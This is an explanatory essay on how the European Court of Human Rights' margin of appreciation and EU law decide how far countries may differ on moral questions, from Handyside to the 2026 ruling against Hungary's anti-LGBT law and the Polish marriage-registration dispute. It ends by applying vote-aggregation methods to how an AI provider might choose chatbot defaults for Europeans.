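Parents who object to their own government's rules cannot rely on EU subsidiarity, but they may have a case under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the national courts reject their claim, they can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its judges decide how far a country may differ from others by applying the *margin of appreciation*, the discretion they leave to states. Like subsidiarity, it does not bind companies, but the judges have spent fifty years applying it to subjects on which Europeans disagree, including in a case about a book of fairy tales with same-sex couples.

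### The Little Red Schoolbook

The European Court of Human Rights gave the classic statement of the margin of appreciation in the *Handyside case* (1976), which arose from a complaint by the London publisher Richard Handyside. In 1971 he was about to bring out an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren aged 12 and over. Of its 208 pages, 26 were about sex. Police seized about 1,200 copies, and a court fined Handyside £50 and ordered the books destroyed.

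Under the Convention, a state may restrict free expression if its law provides for the restriction, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" for that aim. The judges accepted that English law provided for the seizure and that protecting young people's morals was a legitimate aim, so they had to decide whether the seizure was necessary. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the judges did, had split over how the judges should decide this. Most of its members thought the judges should only check that the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the margin. A minority wanted the judges to examine the book themselves.

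The judges would not take the place of the English courts, but they would ask whether those courts had given "relevant and sufficient" reasons. They left national courts this room because they found no uniform conception of morals in the laws of European states, and because opinions were changing fast. National authorities, with their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were in principle better placed to say what morals required. This margin was still subject to European supervision, and freedom of expression also covered ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The judges held that the English courts were entitled to think the book would harm many of its young readers, and found no violation.

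Handyside argued that the English prosecution was unnecessary because the book had already been published in twelve other European countries and nobody had prosecuted it in Northern Ireland. The judges disagreed, since other authorities might have had good local reasons for doing nothing. They also pointed out that the Convention never obliges a state to restrict a right. Each state may therefore protect free expression more than the Convention requires, but not less.

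The margin of appreciation entered the Convention's text only on 1 August 2021, when Protocol No. 15 added it to the preamble. The new passage, which eucrim's *Protocol No. 15 to the ECHR Enters into Force* reproduces, gives states the "primary responsibility" for securing rights, in accordance with the principle of subsidiarity. It adds that they have a margin of appreciation, subject to the Strasbourg court's supervision. Under the Convention, subsidiarity means that national authorities should protect rights first, whereas in EU law it determines who should make a rule. The Strasbourg judges become involved only after someone has tried every remedy at home.

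### What makes the margin wider or narrower

The size of the margin often determines who wins. These are the main factors:

| Factor | Effect on the margin |
| --- | --- |
| States do not agree on how important an interest is or how best to protect it | Wider |
| The question is morally or ethically sensitive | Wider |
| National courts have reviewed the measure carefully | Wider |
| An important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake | Narrower |
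| The restriction falls on a vulnerable group that has suffered discrimination | Narrower |
| States show a clear trend towards stronger protection | Narrower |

For example, the judges applied the factor about vulnerable groups in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), where a man had lost his right to vote because he was under partial guardianship.

Agreement among states is known as *European consensus*, though it doesn't require unanimity and the judges have set no fixed threshold for it. The judges also have no formula for weighing the factors when they conflict, as they do over abortion, which is morally sensitive but also concerns a woman's body and private life.

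### Abortion in Ireland

In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of three women who had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions. Two had wanted abortions for health or well-being reasons that Irish law did not accept. The third had a rare form of cancer and feared that pregnancy would bring it back.

The judges compared Irish law with that of the other states, of which there were then 47 in all. The first two women could have had an abortion on request in about 30 of them. About 40 would have accepted the first woman's health and well-being grounds, and about 35 the second woman's well-being grounds. Only three states were stricter than Ireland. The judges called this a consensus among a substantial majority of states, but they did not let it decide the case. They reasoned as follows:

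1. European states do not agree on when life begins, so each state may decide whether to protect the unborn.
2. The rights claimed for the foetus are inseparable from those of the pregnant woman.
3. A state that has a margin in protecting the foetus therefore also has one in balancing the two.

Ireland had reached its position after long public debate and several referendums. It also let women travel abroad for an abortion and obtain information and medical care at home. The judges acknowledged that the journey had been hard, especially for the first woman, who was poor. But they found, by eleven votes to six, that Ireland had stayed within its margin.

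The six dissenters thought the majority had answered the wrong question. They said a state can leave open when life begins and still decide how much weight a foetus should have against a woman's health, and most European states had decided that in the woman's favour. They called it "a real and dangerous new departure" to let one country's profound moral views override a consensus. Their first point is hard to answer, because almost any practical question on which states agree involves a philosophical one on which they don't. If judges may turn to the philosophical question instead, they can set aside most consensuses.

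Judge Finlay Geoghegan, who voted with the majority, had the opposite worry. She thought the consensus was irrelevant because nothing showed that the other states had weighed the same interests as Ireland. A count of laws would treat two states alike even if one allowed abortion because it gave the foetus no legal interests and the other allowed it to prevent unsafe operations.

The judges ruled unanimously for the third woman. The Irish constitution already allowed an abortion if pregnancy threatened a woman's life, but Ireland had no workable procedure for finding out whether a woman qualified, and she and her doctor risked prosecution if they got it wrong. Ireland had a wide margin in choosing when to allow abortion, but it had to make the rule it chose usable in practice.

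### Counting laws instead of opinions

The first two women also argued that the Irish public had changed its mind. They cited research showing growing support for legal abortion, and a 2007 poll in which 43% agreed that a woman should have the right to an abortion if she considered it in her best interests, while 51% did not. The judges held that these limited polls could not displace the state's account of Irish morals, which rested on the 1983 referendum. When they looked for a European consensus, they considered countries' laws rather than public opinion.

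The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose six of ten countries with equal populations have legalised some practice, and 55% of their people approve of it. The other four ban it, and 20% of their people approve. Then 60% of the countries allow the practice, but only 41% of people across all ten approve. The results could differ even more if the populations were unequal, because a count of laws gives Malta the same weight as Germany.

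Counting laws also hides disagreement within countries, which accounts for most of the variation in Europeans' values. A country whose public is split 51 to 49 on abortion still has only one abortion law. A developer who used European consensus to measure what Europeans think would therefore treat each country as if everyone in it agreed.

Judges have good reasons to prefer laws to polls. A law is binding and public, and a parliament has usually debated it, whereas poll results depend on the wording and on who answers. But laws can lag behind opinion. In 2018, eight years after the judgment, Irish voters removed the abortion ban from their constitution by about two to one. The vote shows how quickly a country's "profound moral values" can stop matching its law, though it doesn't show that the 2007 polls were right about opinion at the time.

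### Crucifixes in Italian classrooms

In *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011), a mother objected to the crucifixes in her sons' state school. The Convention protects parents' right to have their children taught in line with their convictions. In 2009 a Chamber, the ordinary panel of seven judges, unanimously agreed with her. The Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which can rehear important cases, then ruled for Italy by 15 votes to 2.

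This time the laws showed no consensus. The European Court of Human Rights found that only France, Georgia and what is now North Macedonia expressly banned religious symbols in state schools, with exceptions in parts of France. Italy, Austria, Poland and parts of Germany and Switzerland expressly required them. Most states had no specific rules. The Grand Chamber held that each state may in principle decide whether to continue a tradition, but that tradition does not excuse a state from respecting rights.

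Countries could differ as long as they did not indoctrinate pupils. The Grand Chamber considered a crucifix on a wall "an essentially passive symbol", with less influence on pupils than lessons or religious activities. The school did not combine it with compulsory teaching about Christianity, pupils could wear headscarves, and the mother remained free to guide her own children. The judges had no evidence on whether the crucifix affected pupils, so much of this reasoning rests on their own impression. They left room for solutions between banning crucifixes and requiring them. Bavaria, for instance, had kept its classroom crucifixes after losing a case in Germany's constitutional court, but let parents object and seek a compromise.

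Two judges who voted for Italy gave very different reasons. Judge Bonello argued that no supranational court should replace what centuries of history had made part of a nation's identity. Judge Rozakis based his argument on other countries' laws. He thought the court could demand more protection than a state offered only if a great many other states already gave it or there was a clear trend towards it. If most European countries took crucifixes down, Rozakis's argument for Italy would weaken, but Bonello's would hardly change.

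### Assisted dying in Hungary

Dániel Karsai was a Hungarian human rights lawyer with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), an incurable disease that gradually paralyses the body but usually leaves the mind intact. He wanted a doctor to help him die before he lost all ability to move and communicate. Hungarian law made such help a crime, and anyone who helped him could be prosecuted even if he died abroad.

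In June 2024 a Chamber ruled against Karsai by six votes to one. As Health Law Blog Sweden (2024) explains, the judges accepted that deciding when and how to die is part of private life, and that Europe is moving towards allowing more end-of-life choices. But most states still prohibited assisted dying, so Hungary kept a considerable margin. The judges also gave weight to the risks of error and abuse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *No right to assisted dying ruling by ECtHR* (2024). Their central argument was that Karsai had not disputed having access to good palliative care.

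That argument may not hold for Hungary in general. Judit Sándor, one of the experts who gave evidence to the European Court of Human Rights, said there seemed to be too few hospice places for everyone who needed one. Palliative care also does not address the suffering of someone whose main complaint is that life has lost its meaning. The other expert, the French palliative care doctor Régis Aubry, called this "existential suffering" and said no medication could treat it.

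The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union cited a 2023 online survey of 923 people, most of whom supported euthanasia under certain conditions. The government replied that public opinion could not be a source of international law, and that people answering such polls might not have considered the risks.

The margin also lets Belgium allow euthanasia, which Hungary punishes. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), a son complained about his mother's death by euthanasia. The judges held that the right to life does not rule out legal euthanasia if there are sufficient safeguards, though they found that Belgium's review of the death had not been independent enough. *Right to Self-determined Death, European Court, and European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) suggests that by deferring to countries in this way, the court abandons its duty to protect rights uniformly across Europe.

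### Same-sex couples in Russia

In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), three same-sex couples complained that they could not marry or enter any other formal union. According to Law & Religion UK's *Is there a right to same-sex marriage under the ECHR?*, Russia asked the judges to consider attitudes in Russian society. The Grand Chamber ruled for the couples, refusing to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's acceptance.

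Two of the narrowing factors applied together. Recognition of a relationship concerns "particularly important facets" of a person's identity, in the words of Scottish Legal News' *Russia violated Article 8 by failing to recognise same-sex couples*. The laws of most European states also showed a clear trend towards recognition, and by then 30 states recognised same-sex couples in some form. The margin was therefore "significantly reduced" on whether to recognise such couples, according to the case note *Strasbourg, Russia and the right to same sex marriage*. States kept more freedom over how to do so. None has to open marriage to same-sex couples, and a civil partnership can be enough.

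This had little effect in Russia, which had already left the Council of Europe, but the principle binds the states that remain. In December 2023 the judges applied it to Poland.

About 30 states also allowed abortion on request in 2010, and about 40 would have accepted the first Irish woman's grounds. But agreement among states helped decide the Russian case and not the Irish one. The best explanation is that the judges saw a competing interest in the Irish case, the life of the unborn, whereas recognising a same-sex couple takes nothing comparable from anyone else. On this reading, a majority's moral views can support a state's case when it is balancing one person's interests against another's, but cannot on their own justify withholding a right from a minority.

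### A book of fairy tales in Lithuania

*Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023) is the most similar case the judges have decided to the teacher's bedtime story. Neringa Macatė wrote a children's book of fairy tales, two of which featured same-sex couples. A Lithuanian law treats information as harmful to minors if it encourages a concept of marriage and family different from the one in the country's constitution or civil code. An official inspectorate applied this law to the two tales and recommended a warning label (PILA, *ECtHR ruled that labelling a book of fairy tales as harmful*, 2023). The university that published the book suspended distribution, then resumed it a year later with a label saying that the book might harm children under 14.

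In *Macatė v. Lithuania*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression. Voorhoof (2023) notes that the tales at issue contained nothing sexually explicit and did not promote same-sex families over others. The judges believed Lithuania had meant to stop children from reading tales that presented same-sex relationships as essentially equivalent to different-sex ones. The Court held that a restriction based solely on sexual orientation is incompatible with the equality, pluralism and tolerance of a democratic society.

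Human rights judges upheld England's 1971 destruction of a children's book but ruled against Lithuania for putting a warning label on one. Attitudes had changed between the two cases, but the cases were also decided at different stages of the judges' analysis. In *Handyside*, the English case, the judges accepted England's aim and left it a margin in deciding what that aim required. In the Lithuanian case, they examined the aim itself more closely than usual, as Milkaitė (2023) emphasises in *Macatė v. Lithuania, Open Minds, Open Hearts*. They found the aim illegitimate, so Lithuania could not rely on a margin in choosing how to pursue it.

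The ruling limits how a state may treat a story because of the couples in it, but it does not require any author, school or company to write about two mothers.

### The case against the doctrine

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, objects that deference to states fails minorities. National majorities make national laws, and a minority goes to an international court because it lost at home. If the judges defer to the national majority, the minority loses again. The Russian and Lithuanian judgments partly answer this objection, because in both the judges sided with a minority against its government. Karsai's case is more troubling because people with ALS are few and often die within a few years, so they have little chance of changing the law through elections.

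The legal philosopher George Letsas objects to using consensus at all, because rights are supposed to protect people from majorities and so should not depend on what most states think. Under the consensus approach, a same-sex couple in 1990 had no right to recognition and an identical couple in 2023 did, only because parliaments in other countries had passed new laws. If recognition is a matter of equal respect, the first couple deserved it too. Ireland's government used similar reasoning in 2010 to argue against a right. It told the judges that rights do not depend on the popular will, so other states' abortion laws could not create one.

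Other critics doubt the method more than the principle. According to the case note *A, B & C v Ireland, Decision of 17 December 2010*, some scholars find the way judges identify a consensus subjective and lacking in rigour. The crucifix case supports the criticism that the results are unpredictable. ASIL's *Towards a Less Secular Europe?* points out that the Grand Chamber reversed a unanimous ruling on the same facts. A lawyer advising the Italian government in 2009 could hardly have predicted the outcome. Such outcomes depend heavily on how broadly the judges frame the question, and they have no rule for deciding that.

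### The case for it

One defence is democratic legitimacy. Irish voters had voted on abortion three times before the 2010 judgment and could do so again, but they had no power to vote out the judges in Strasbourg. When reasonable people disagree about a moral question, there is a good case for letting those who must live with the answer decide it. This defence depends on how democratic the country is, so it is much stronger for Ireland, which held open debates and referendums, than for Russia. It is also weaker where the people affected have no real chance of persuading the majority.

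The other main defence is that the court has a subsidiary role. It has no police or army, and relies on governments to carry out its judgments. If it demanded far more than most states accept, some might ignore it or leave, and their people would lose the protection they have. Relying on consensus also restrains the judges. Letsas wants them to use moral reasoning to work out what rights require, but judges from 46 countries would often reach different answers. Counting laws at least gives them a basis outside their own opinions, and gives governments some warning that the margin is narrowing.

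These replies give stronger reasons for a court to move slowly than for concluding that the people who lose their cases have no right to what they sought. Karsai could accept that a court has reasons to wait for other states and still think Hungary wronged him.

### The doctrine after 2021

According to ECHR Blog's *Blog Symposium on Protocol 15 ECHR* (2021), many of the court's critics hoped that the new passage in the preamble would stop the court from intruding on national choices. The judgments since then do not show a general retreat. The judges ruled against Russia and Lithuania in 2023 and for Hungary in 2024, using much the same factors as before. The passage may have changed little because it mentions the court's supervision as well as the states' margin.

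Governments are still asking for more discretion. In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, including Italy, Denmark and Poland, published an open letter arguing that the court's interpretation of the Convention had in some cases limited their ability to make political decisions. Their main concern was the expulsion of foreign criminals, not family life or religion.

The ruling on assisted dying seems the most likely of those described here to change. The judges said the need for legal measures should be kept under review, and Spain, Portugal and Austria have all legalised some form of assisted dying since the pandemic began. If enough other countries follow, a Hungarian patient could bring a case like Karsai's and win, even if Hungarian law and opinion had not changed.

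## Where does EU law stop national difference?

The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg also has to decide how far countries may differ. Its cases usually begin when someone or something crosses a border, such as a couple or a service, and the country wins many of them.

### A laser game in Bonn

In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice let Germany ban a game that was legal in Britain. The company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser beams at sensors on each other's jackets. The city's police authority prohibited games in which people shot at human targets, arguing that playing at killing offended human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable. Omega used equipment from a British company, so the ban restricted trade in services between two member states.

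The judges agreed that the ban was a restriction but found it justified. They held that human dignity is also a principle of EU law, and that a state protecting it does not need to show that every other state shares its view of how to do so. The ban also went no further than necessary, because Omega could still offer laser games without human targets.

Germany could therefore ban the game without a European consensus, and Britain could still allow it. But the German ban treated all players alike, whereas Hungary in 2021 restricted books, programmes and advertisements because of the kind of people they portrayed.

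### What Hungary prohibited

Hungary's parliament passed Law LXXIX in June 2021 and presented it as protection for children against paedophiles. The law prohibited or restricted content for under-18s if a defining element was homosexuality, gender reassignment, or a gender identity that differs from a person's sex at birth. Río Santos (2026) explains in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* that the law amended four existing laws, on child protection, advertising, the media and public education. Broadcasters, for instance, could show the affected programmes only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

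The ban also applied to content that was not sexual. *La historia interminable de los valores europeos* (Martín Rodríguez, 2026) stresses that it covered the ordinary lives of gay and transgender people. A drama about two wives buying a house could therefore have fallen under the ban, while the same drama about a husband and wife would not.

The European Commission took Hungary to court in December 2022. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament supported the Commission, more than in any earlier case of this kind. The Court thought the case important enough for all its judges to hear it, and on 21 April 2026 they ruled against Hungary on every ground.

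### From the market to the Charter

The judges started with the internal market. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Values of the European Union* (2026), they found that the law restricted services by limiting what media companies and other providers could produce and distribute. This restriction also made the law subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law.

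As in *Omega*, a state can justify such a restriction. The judges accepted the best interests of children, and parents' right to have their children taught in line with their convictions, as reasons Hungary could legitimately give in principle. They also held that where the EU has no common rules, each state has room to decide what content could harm minors. So Hungary could have been stricter than Sweden about violence or explicit sex on television.

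But states must use that room in line with the Charter, which prohibits discrimination based on sex or sexual orientation. Hungary's rules treated any depiction of homosexuality or gender transition as harmful to children, whatever it showed. The judges found that this favoured some identities and orientations and stigmatised the rest, and so undermined the *essence* of the right not to suffer discrimination, meaning the core that a state may not restrict for any reason. Neither children's interests nor parents' convictions could therefore be weighed against that core to justify the law. The judges also rejected Hungary's arguments from subsidiarity and precaution.

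Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the judges on the case, put more weight on evidence than they did. As Río Santos recounts, she found that Hungary could not show that the content harmed children, so the ban rested on a value judgement. The judges also denied that such content is harmful in itself, but their argument about essence did not depend on this. Hungary could therefore use a study that claimed to find harm against Ćapeta's argument, but not against the argument about essence.

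The judges pointed out that a state can protect minors from unsuitable programmes without discriminating. For example, a rule against explicit sex scenes before 10 p.m. can apply to every couple.

The judges then considered the Charter rights separately and found that Hungary had violated the right to private and family life, freedom of expression and human dignity. It was the first time the Court had found a violation of human dignity. The law's rules treated gay and transgender people as a threat to society, and its title put them alongside convicted paedophiles. The judges wrote that this created or reinforced their social "invisibility", an idea that Río Santos traces to Strasbourg cases including the one about the Lithuanian fairy tales. In 2004, by contrast, dignity had helped Germany defend a ban.

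(Hungary also lost on data protection, because the law was too vague about who could look up sex offenders' criminal records. This had nothing to do with the rest of the case.)

### The first separate breach of Article 2

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. It describes these values as common to the member states. The Court had often cited them in support of more specific rules, but had never found that a member state had breached Article 2 itself. Article 7 sets out a procedure for punishing such breaches, but it depends on agreement among governments and has never led to sanctions against Hungary or Poland.

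The judges first decided that Article 2 creates legal duties. They reasoned that a country must respect the values in Article 2 to join the Union and may not disregard them afterwards, a conclusion quoted in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026). They then held that the Court could enforce these duties, because the treaties give it general authority to see that states obey EU law and make no exception for Article 2.

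The judges held that a breach violates Article 2 only if it is "manifest and particularly serious", and so incompatible with the Union's identity as a common legal order in a pluralist society. If every violation of a directive or a Charter right also violated Article 2, the limits on when the Charter applies would mean little. Even several violations of Charter rights are at most evidence of such a breach. Hungary's law met the test because it was a coordinated series of discriminatory measures and associated minorities with paedophilia in a way that could encourage hatred.

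Hungary's last defence was Article 4(2), which requires the Union to respect its members' national identities. The judges replied that states have some freedom in how they apply the common values in Article 2, but that the duty to respect those values is the same in every country. Article 4(2) therefore protects a national identity only if it is compatible with Article 2.

The three kinds of rule work differently:

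| Rule | When it binds a state | Can the state justify a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to provide services | When its law restricts services in the internal market | Yes, for a good reason and if it goes no further than necessary |
| Charter rights | When it acts within the scope of EU law | Often, but not if it undermines the essence of a right, and never for human dignity |
| Article 2 values | Lawyers disagree | No, and national identity is not a defence |

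### How far does Article 2 reach?

Lucia Serena Rossi, a judge at the Court of Justice until 2024, reads the judgment narrowly. In *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), published by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), she argues that triggering Article 2 is "a matter of scale" and that only structural rules that lead to serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights are enough. On this reading, a national programme to remove books about two mothers from school libraries might breach Article 2, but a single school that removed one such book would not, even if it broke some other rule.

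Rossi approves of the high threshold because it protects national sovereignty and keeps the Union within its powers. The word "systemic" is partly her interpretation, but it fits the weight the judges gave to coordination across four laws. Río Santos identifies three features that together put Hungary over the threshold: one discriminatory premise in every sector, no scientific basis for it, and the insult in the title. It is still unclear how much of this combination a case needs, and whether Article 2 would apply if a government removed only the insult. The law would probably fail anyway, because the argument about the essence of the ban on discrimination doesn't depend on the title.

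Pablo Martín Rodríguez, a professor of international law at Granada, has no sympathy for the Hungarian law and agrees that it violated the Charter, but he objects to the further conclusions the Court based on that finding.

His first complaint is that the threshold is unclear. Some paragraphs suggest that it depends on the number and gravity of the violations, while others suggest the vaguer test of whether a law conflicts with the Union's identity. A government would therefore have trouble knowing in advance whether its law breached Article 2.

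Martín Rodríguez is more worried that Article 2 might apply outside the areas that EU law covers. The member states gave up powers only in specific fields, and the treaty's text does not say that they accepted a general duty, enforceable by the Court of Justice, to respect the values everywhere else. Earlier duties of this type had limits. For example, the duty to keep courts independent covers only courts that may rule on EU law. He finds no such limit in Article 2, and thinks the judgment gives reason to suspect the Court wants none. Other lawyers, including Laurent Pech, read the same passages the opposite way.

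He also considers an independent duty unnecessary because, if a value runs through all EU law, a serious attack on it will always violate some more specific rule as well. Rossi partly agrees, since she finds it hard to think of a case that would violate Article 2 alone. The examples she does give are a coup and a government that suspends elections. Most people would want the Union to be able to respond to those, but a national constitutional court might say that the Union had exceeded its powers by doing so. Martín Rodríguez fears that the ruling will encourage such claims.

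Another objection, which Martín Rodríguez attributes to the commentator Riedl, is that the Court has made each country's constitutional identity depend on the European one. The treaty gives the articles on common values and national identity equal rank, yet the first now determines what the second protects. The Court's position is easier to defend if the common values are few and the threshold for a breach is high, because most national differences will then never conflict with them. That defense weakens as the judges derive more detailed duties from words like "equality".

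The dispute had little practical effect in this case. Hungary had to change its law because it had breached market rules and the Charter, whether or not it had also breached Article 2. The Article 2 finding adds a public condemnation and a precedent for later cases.

### What Hungary has done since

Viktor Orbán's government had passed the law. He lost a general election about a week before the judgment, and Péter Magyar replaced him as prime minister in May. In September Magyar announced amendments to the law, which could also help Hungary get more EU funding, according to Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling* (2026).

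Parliament passed them on 13 October 2026 by 139 votes to 51, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The text no longer bans depicting or promoting sexual and gender diversity, and instead aims to protect under-18s from material that could "seriously impair the child’s physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development". This is close to the wording of EU media rules, and it returns Hungary to the area in which the Court lets states make their own judgements. The wording is also vague, so much will depend on how officials apply it.

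Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) quotes the state secretary Szilvia Gyurkó calling the old link between child protection and sexual orientation "a flawed paradigm". Orbán's party, Fidesz, voted against the change and accused the government of making the law ineffective under EU pressure. Human rights advocates welcomed the change but want parliament to review other laws from the Orbán years. Some of the last of those laws amended the constitution and the law on assembly to ban public LGBTQ events. De Groot, who works for the European Parliament's research service, thinks the assembly ban breaches Article 2 too.

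The judges do not deserve all the credit for this. A state that loses such a case must comply without delay, and the Commission can ask for fines if it does not. But Hungary complied after its voters had chosen a different government, so we cannot tell how Orbán would have responded or whether fines would have moved him.

### Same-sex marriages in Polish registers

Martín Rodríguez distinguishes a policy of stigmatising a minority from questions such as who may marry, on which he thinks states have real room to differ. A dispute in Poland shows that EU law can limit this room too, for a different reason.

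Jakub Cupriak-Trojan and Mateusz Trojan married in Germany in 2018 and later moved to Poland. A Polish registry refused to record their marriage certificate because Polish law does not allow two men to marry. In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the couple. According to the Court's summary, *Citizenship of the Union* (2025), a member state must recognise a same-sex marriage that two EU citizens lawfully concluded in another member state while using their right to move and live there.

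EU law does not require Poland to let same-sex couples marry there, as Agence Europe's *Member States have obligation to recognise same-sex marriages* notes. Poland can also choose its own procedure for recognising foreign marriages, but EU Law Analysis' *The Wojewoda Mazowiecki ruling* (2026) explains that the procedure must not make EU rights impossible or excessively difficult to use. Poland recognises other foreign marriages by copying the certificate into its civil register. It had no equivalent procedure for same-sex couples, so it had to copy their certificates too.

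This limit is narrower than the one applied to Hungary. It protects people who have built a family life in one country and then move to another, so it does not help a same-sex couple who have always lived in Kraków.

Polish courts then gave conflicting answers. The Supreme Administrative Court, which hears disputes between citizens and public authorities, followed the EU Court of Justice on 20 March 2026 and ordered registries to copy such certificates. According to *Poland* (Hallam, 2026), the court held that copying them did not violate Poland's national identity. In May the government issued a regulation replacing the separate "man" and "woman" fields on the official forms with "man/woman".

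On 28 July the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews whether laws and regulations comply with the constitution, ruled the other way. Members of parliament from the opposition party Law and Justice (PiS) had challenged the new forms. A panel of three judges unanimously found the regulation partly unconstitutional on two grounds (Notes from Poland, *Polish court finds regulation allowing foreign same-sex marriage registration unconstitutional*, 2026). First, a minister may use a regulation to implement existing law but not to change matters reserved for parliament or the constitution. Second, the forms recorded as marriages some relationships that do not fit Article 18 of the constitution, which places marriage, "being a union of a man and a woman", under the state's protection.

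The Tribunal called its ruling final, and on paper it removes the basis for the new forms, but it has not stopped them. The government says the ruling has no legal force, because the Tribunal includes judges whom earlier Polish and European rulings found illegitimate. The dispute goes back to 2015, when the president refused to swear in three lawfully elected judges and PiS filled their places. Notes from Poland's *Regulation on recognising foreign same-sex marriages comes into force in Poland* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 23 August as planned, and that all registries can now record these marriages. The mayor of one town in a conservative region has declared that his office will not record them.

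The Tribunal's ruling did not cancel Poland's duty under EU law. Warsaw and Wrocław had begun to register couples before the new forms took effect, so the forms may not be essential. But a couple's position now depends partly on the government being willing to ignore the Tribunal, and a later government might not be.

The government's answer does not settle the meaning of Article 18, which is open to fair dispute whoever sits on the Tribunal. Some scholars read it as a definition that excludes any recognition of same-sex marriages. I-CONnect's *The curious life of Article 18* describes the opposing view of the lawyer Ewa Łętowska, who reads it as a minimum, under which the state must protect marriages between men and women and parliament may extend protection to others. It is also unclear how much registration gives a couple. Verfassungsblog's *A Prematurely Hailed Victory* (2026) argues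 that its effects are limited while Polish law has no form of same-sex union. The president recently vetoed a bill that would have given some rights to unmarried couples.

### Few floors, with disputed edges

In the terms used for AI systems, the Hungarian and Polish rulings set narrow floors that no member state may go below. The Court ruled out treating a minority's mere visibility as harmful, and refusing to recognise a marriage because the couple moved. A country can still decide who may marry at home, what children learn about families, and which programmes are too violent for the early evening. These floors leave most choices to others, as do the short lists of absolute rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents.

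They also bind majorities. An elected parliament passed the Hungarian law, and the Court did not ask how many Hungarians supported it or need to show that most Europeans opposed it. Article 2 describes its values as common to the member states, but this is a legal commitment that governments made when they joined, not a finding about public opinion. Surveys find broad support for such values in the abstract but wide gaps between countries on homosexuality, so the Court set this floor on one of the subjects that most divide Europeans. The usual argument for doing so is that rights protect minorities from majorities, and that argument does not depend on what the surveys found.

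The disagreement is mainly about how much each floor requires. Hungary's government accepted human dignity and equality as values but denied that its law violated them. In Poland, one court saw copying a certificate as a duty to people who move, while another thought it changed the meaning of marriage. Dignity was used to support a ban in Bonn and to help defeat one in Budapest, so writing the word into a value specification would carry the same disagreement into an AI system.

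## What happens when values are added up across people and countries?

A provider might want to know what most Europeans think so that it can choose a default they want, although the Court of Justice did not need to know this to rule against Hungary. To find out, the provider would have to combine the answers of people in different countries, and several reasonable ways of doing this can give opposite results from the same answers.

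### Counting people and counting countries

Suppose a union has three countries, A, B and C, with nine people each. Everyone votes on whether chatbots should by default treat having two mothers as ordinary in bedtime stories. A and B each vote 5–4 in favour, and C votes 9–0 against. The default wins in two of the three countries, but only 10 of the 27 people voted for it.

This happens because a count of countries ignores the size of each majority, so A's 5–4 counts as much as C's 9–0. For a similar reason, a candidate can win an American presidential election with fewer votes than their opponent. In a union of 27 equally large countries, a default could win with the support of just over half the people in 14 of them, or about 26% of the union. If the countries differed in size and the 14 were the smallest, the share could be even lower.

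Counting people gives everybody an equal say in the default, as members of one European public. Counting countries treats the default as an agreement among nations and stops large countries from outvoting small ones. The Strasbourg judges count countries when they look for a European consensus. Counting people has a drawback too, because C's unanimous voters would set the default for A and B, where small majorities want something else.

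We can also ask how many people would get the default they voted for:

- 10 of 27 if the whole union treats two mothers as ordinary
- 17 of 27 if the whole union does not
- 19 of 27 if each country follows its own majority
- 27 of 27 if each person chooses

Smaller units always do at least as well by this measure. But the measure assumes that people care only about their own chatbot and that they will choose one. Someone still has to set the default for those who don't choose.

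### The EU's compromises

The EU combines the two ways of counting. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, about 80% of EU legislation passes by a double majority of national ministers. At least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the Union's population, must vote in favour. Under the treaty text in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*, a blocking minority needs at least four members, so three large states cannot stop a law on their own.

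If each minister follows the majority at home, the default passes this test, because A and B make up two thirds of the countries and have two thirds of the people. The population requirement counts all nine residents of A as supporters, including the four who voted against the default. A default could therefore meet the 65% requirement with the support of just over 32.5% of the people.

The European Parliament gives small states more seats per person. When the European Council (2023) last set the distribution, it applied *degressive proportionality*, under which larger states get more seats but also have more people per seat. No state gets fewer than six seats or more than 96. Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified* lists 96 of the 720 seats for Germany and six for Malta. Germany therefore has roughly 870,000 people per seat and Malta about 90,000.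 But a country's members can vote on different sides, so their votes can reflect disagreement within its public.

Now compare the original union with one in which A and B have nine people each, all in favour, and C has 27, all against. Suppose that its parliament gives A and B three seats each and C five, and that members of parliament divide as their voters do. (The rule about four blocking members makes no sense in a union of three, so the table leaves it out.)

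| Rule | Votes of 5–4, 5–4 and 0–9 | Votes of 9–0, 9–0 and 0–27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count people | 37%: fails | 40%: fails |
| Count countries | 2 of 3: passes | 2 of 3: passes |
| Double majority | 2 of 3, with 67% of the population: passes | 2 of 3, with 40% of the population: fails |
| Seats that favour small states | 37% of seats: fails | 55% of seats: passes |

The two compromises conflict in both unions. Most EU laws need approval from both the Council and Parliament, so neither union would adopt the default as a law.

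That result is workable for ordinary laws, because the existing law stays in force. But a chatbot always has some default, and the opposite default would also fail, since only C's minister would vote for it. A provider that adopted the EU's rules for changing its defaults would therefore often keep whatever it had chosen at the start. Requiring broad agreement guards against hasty change, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the first version.

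### Finding the closest compromise

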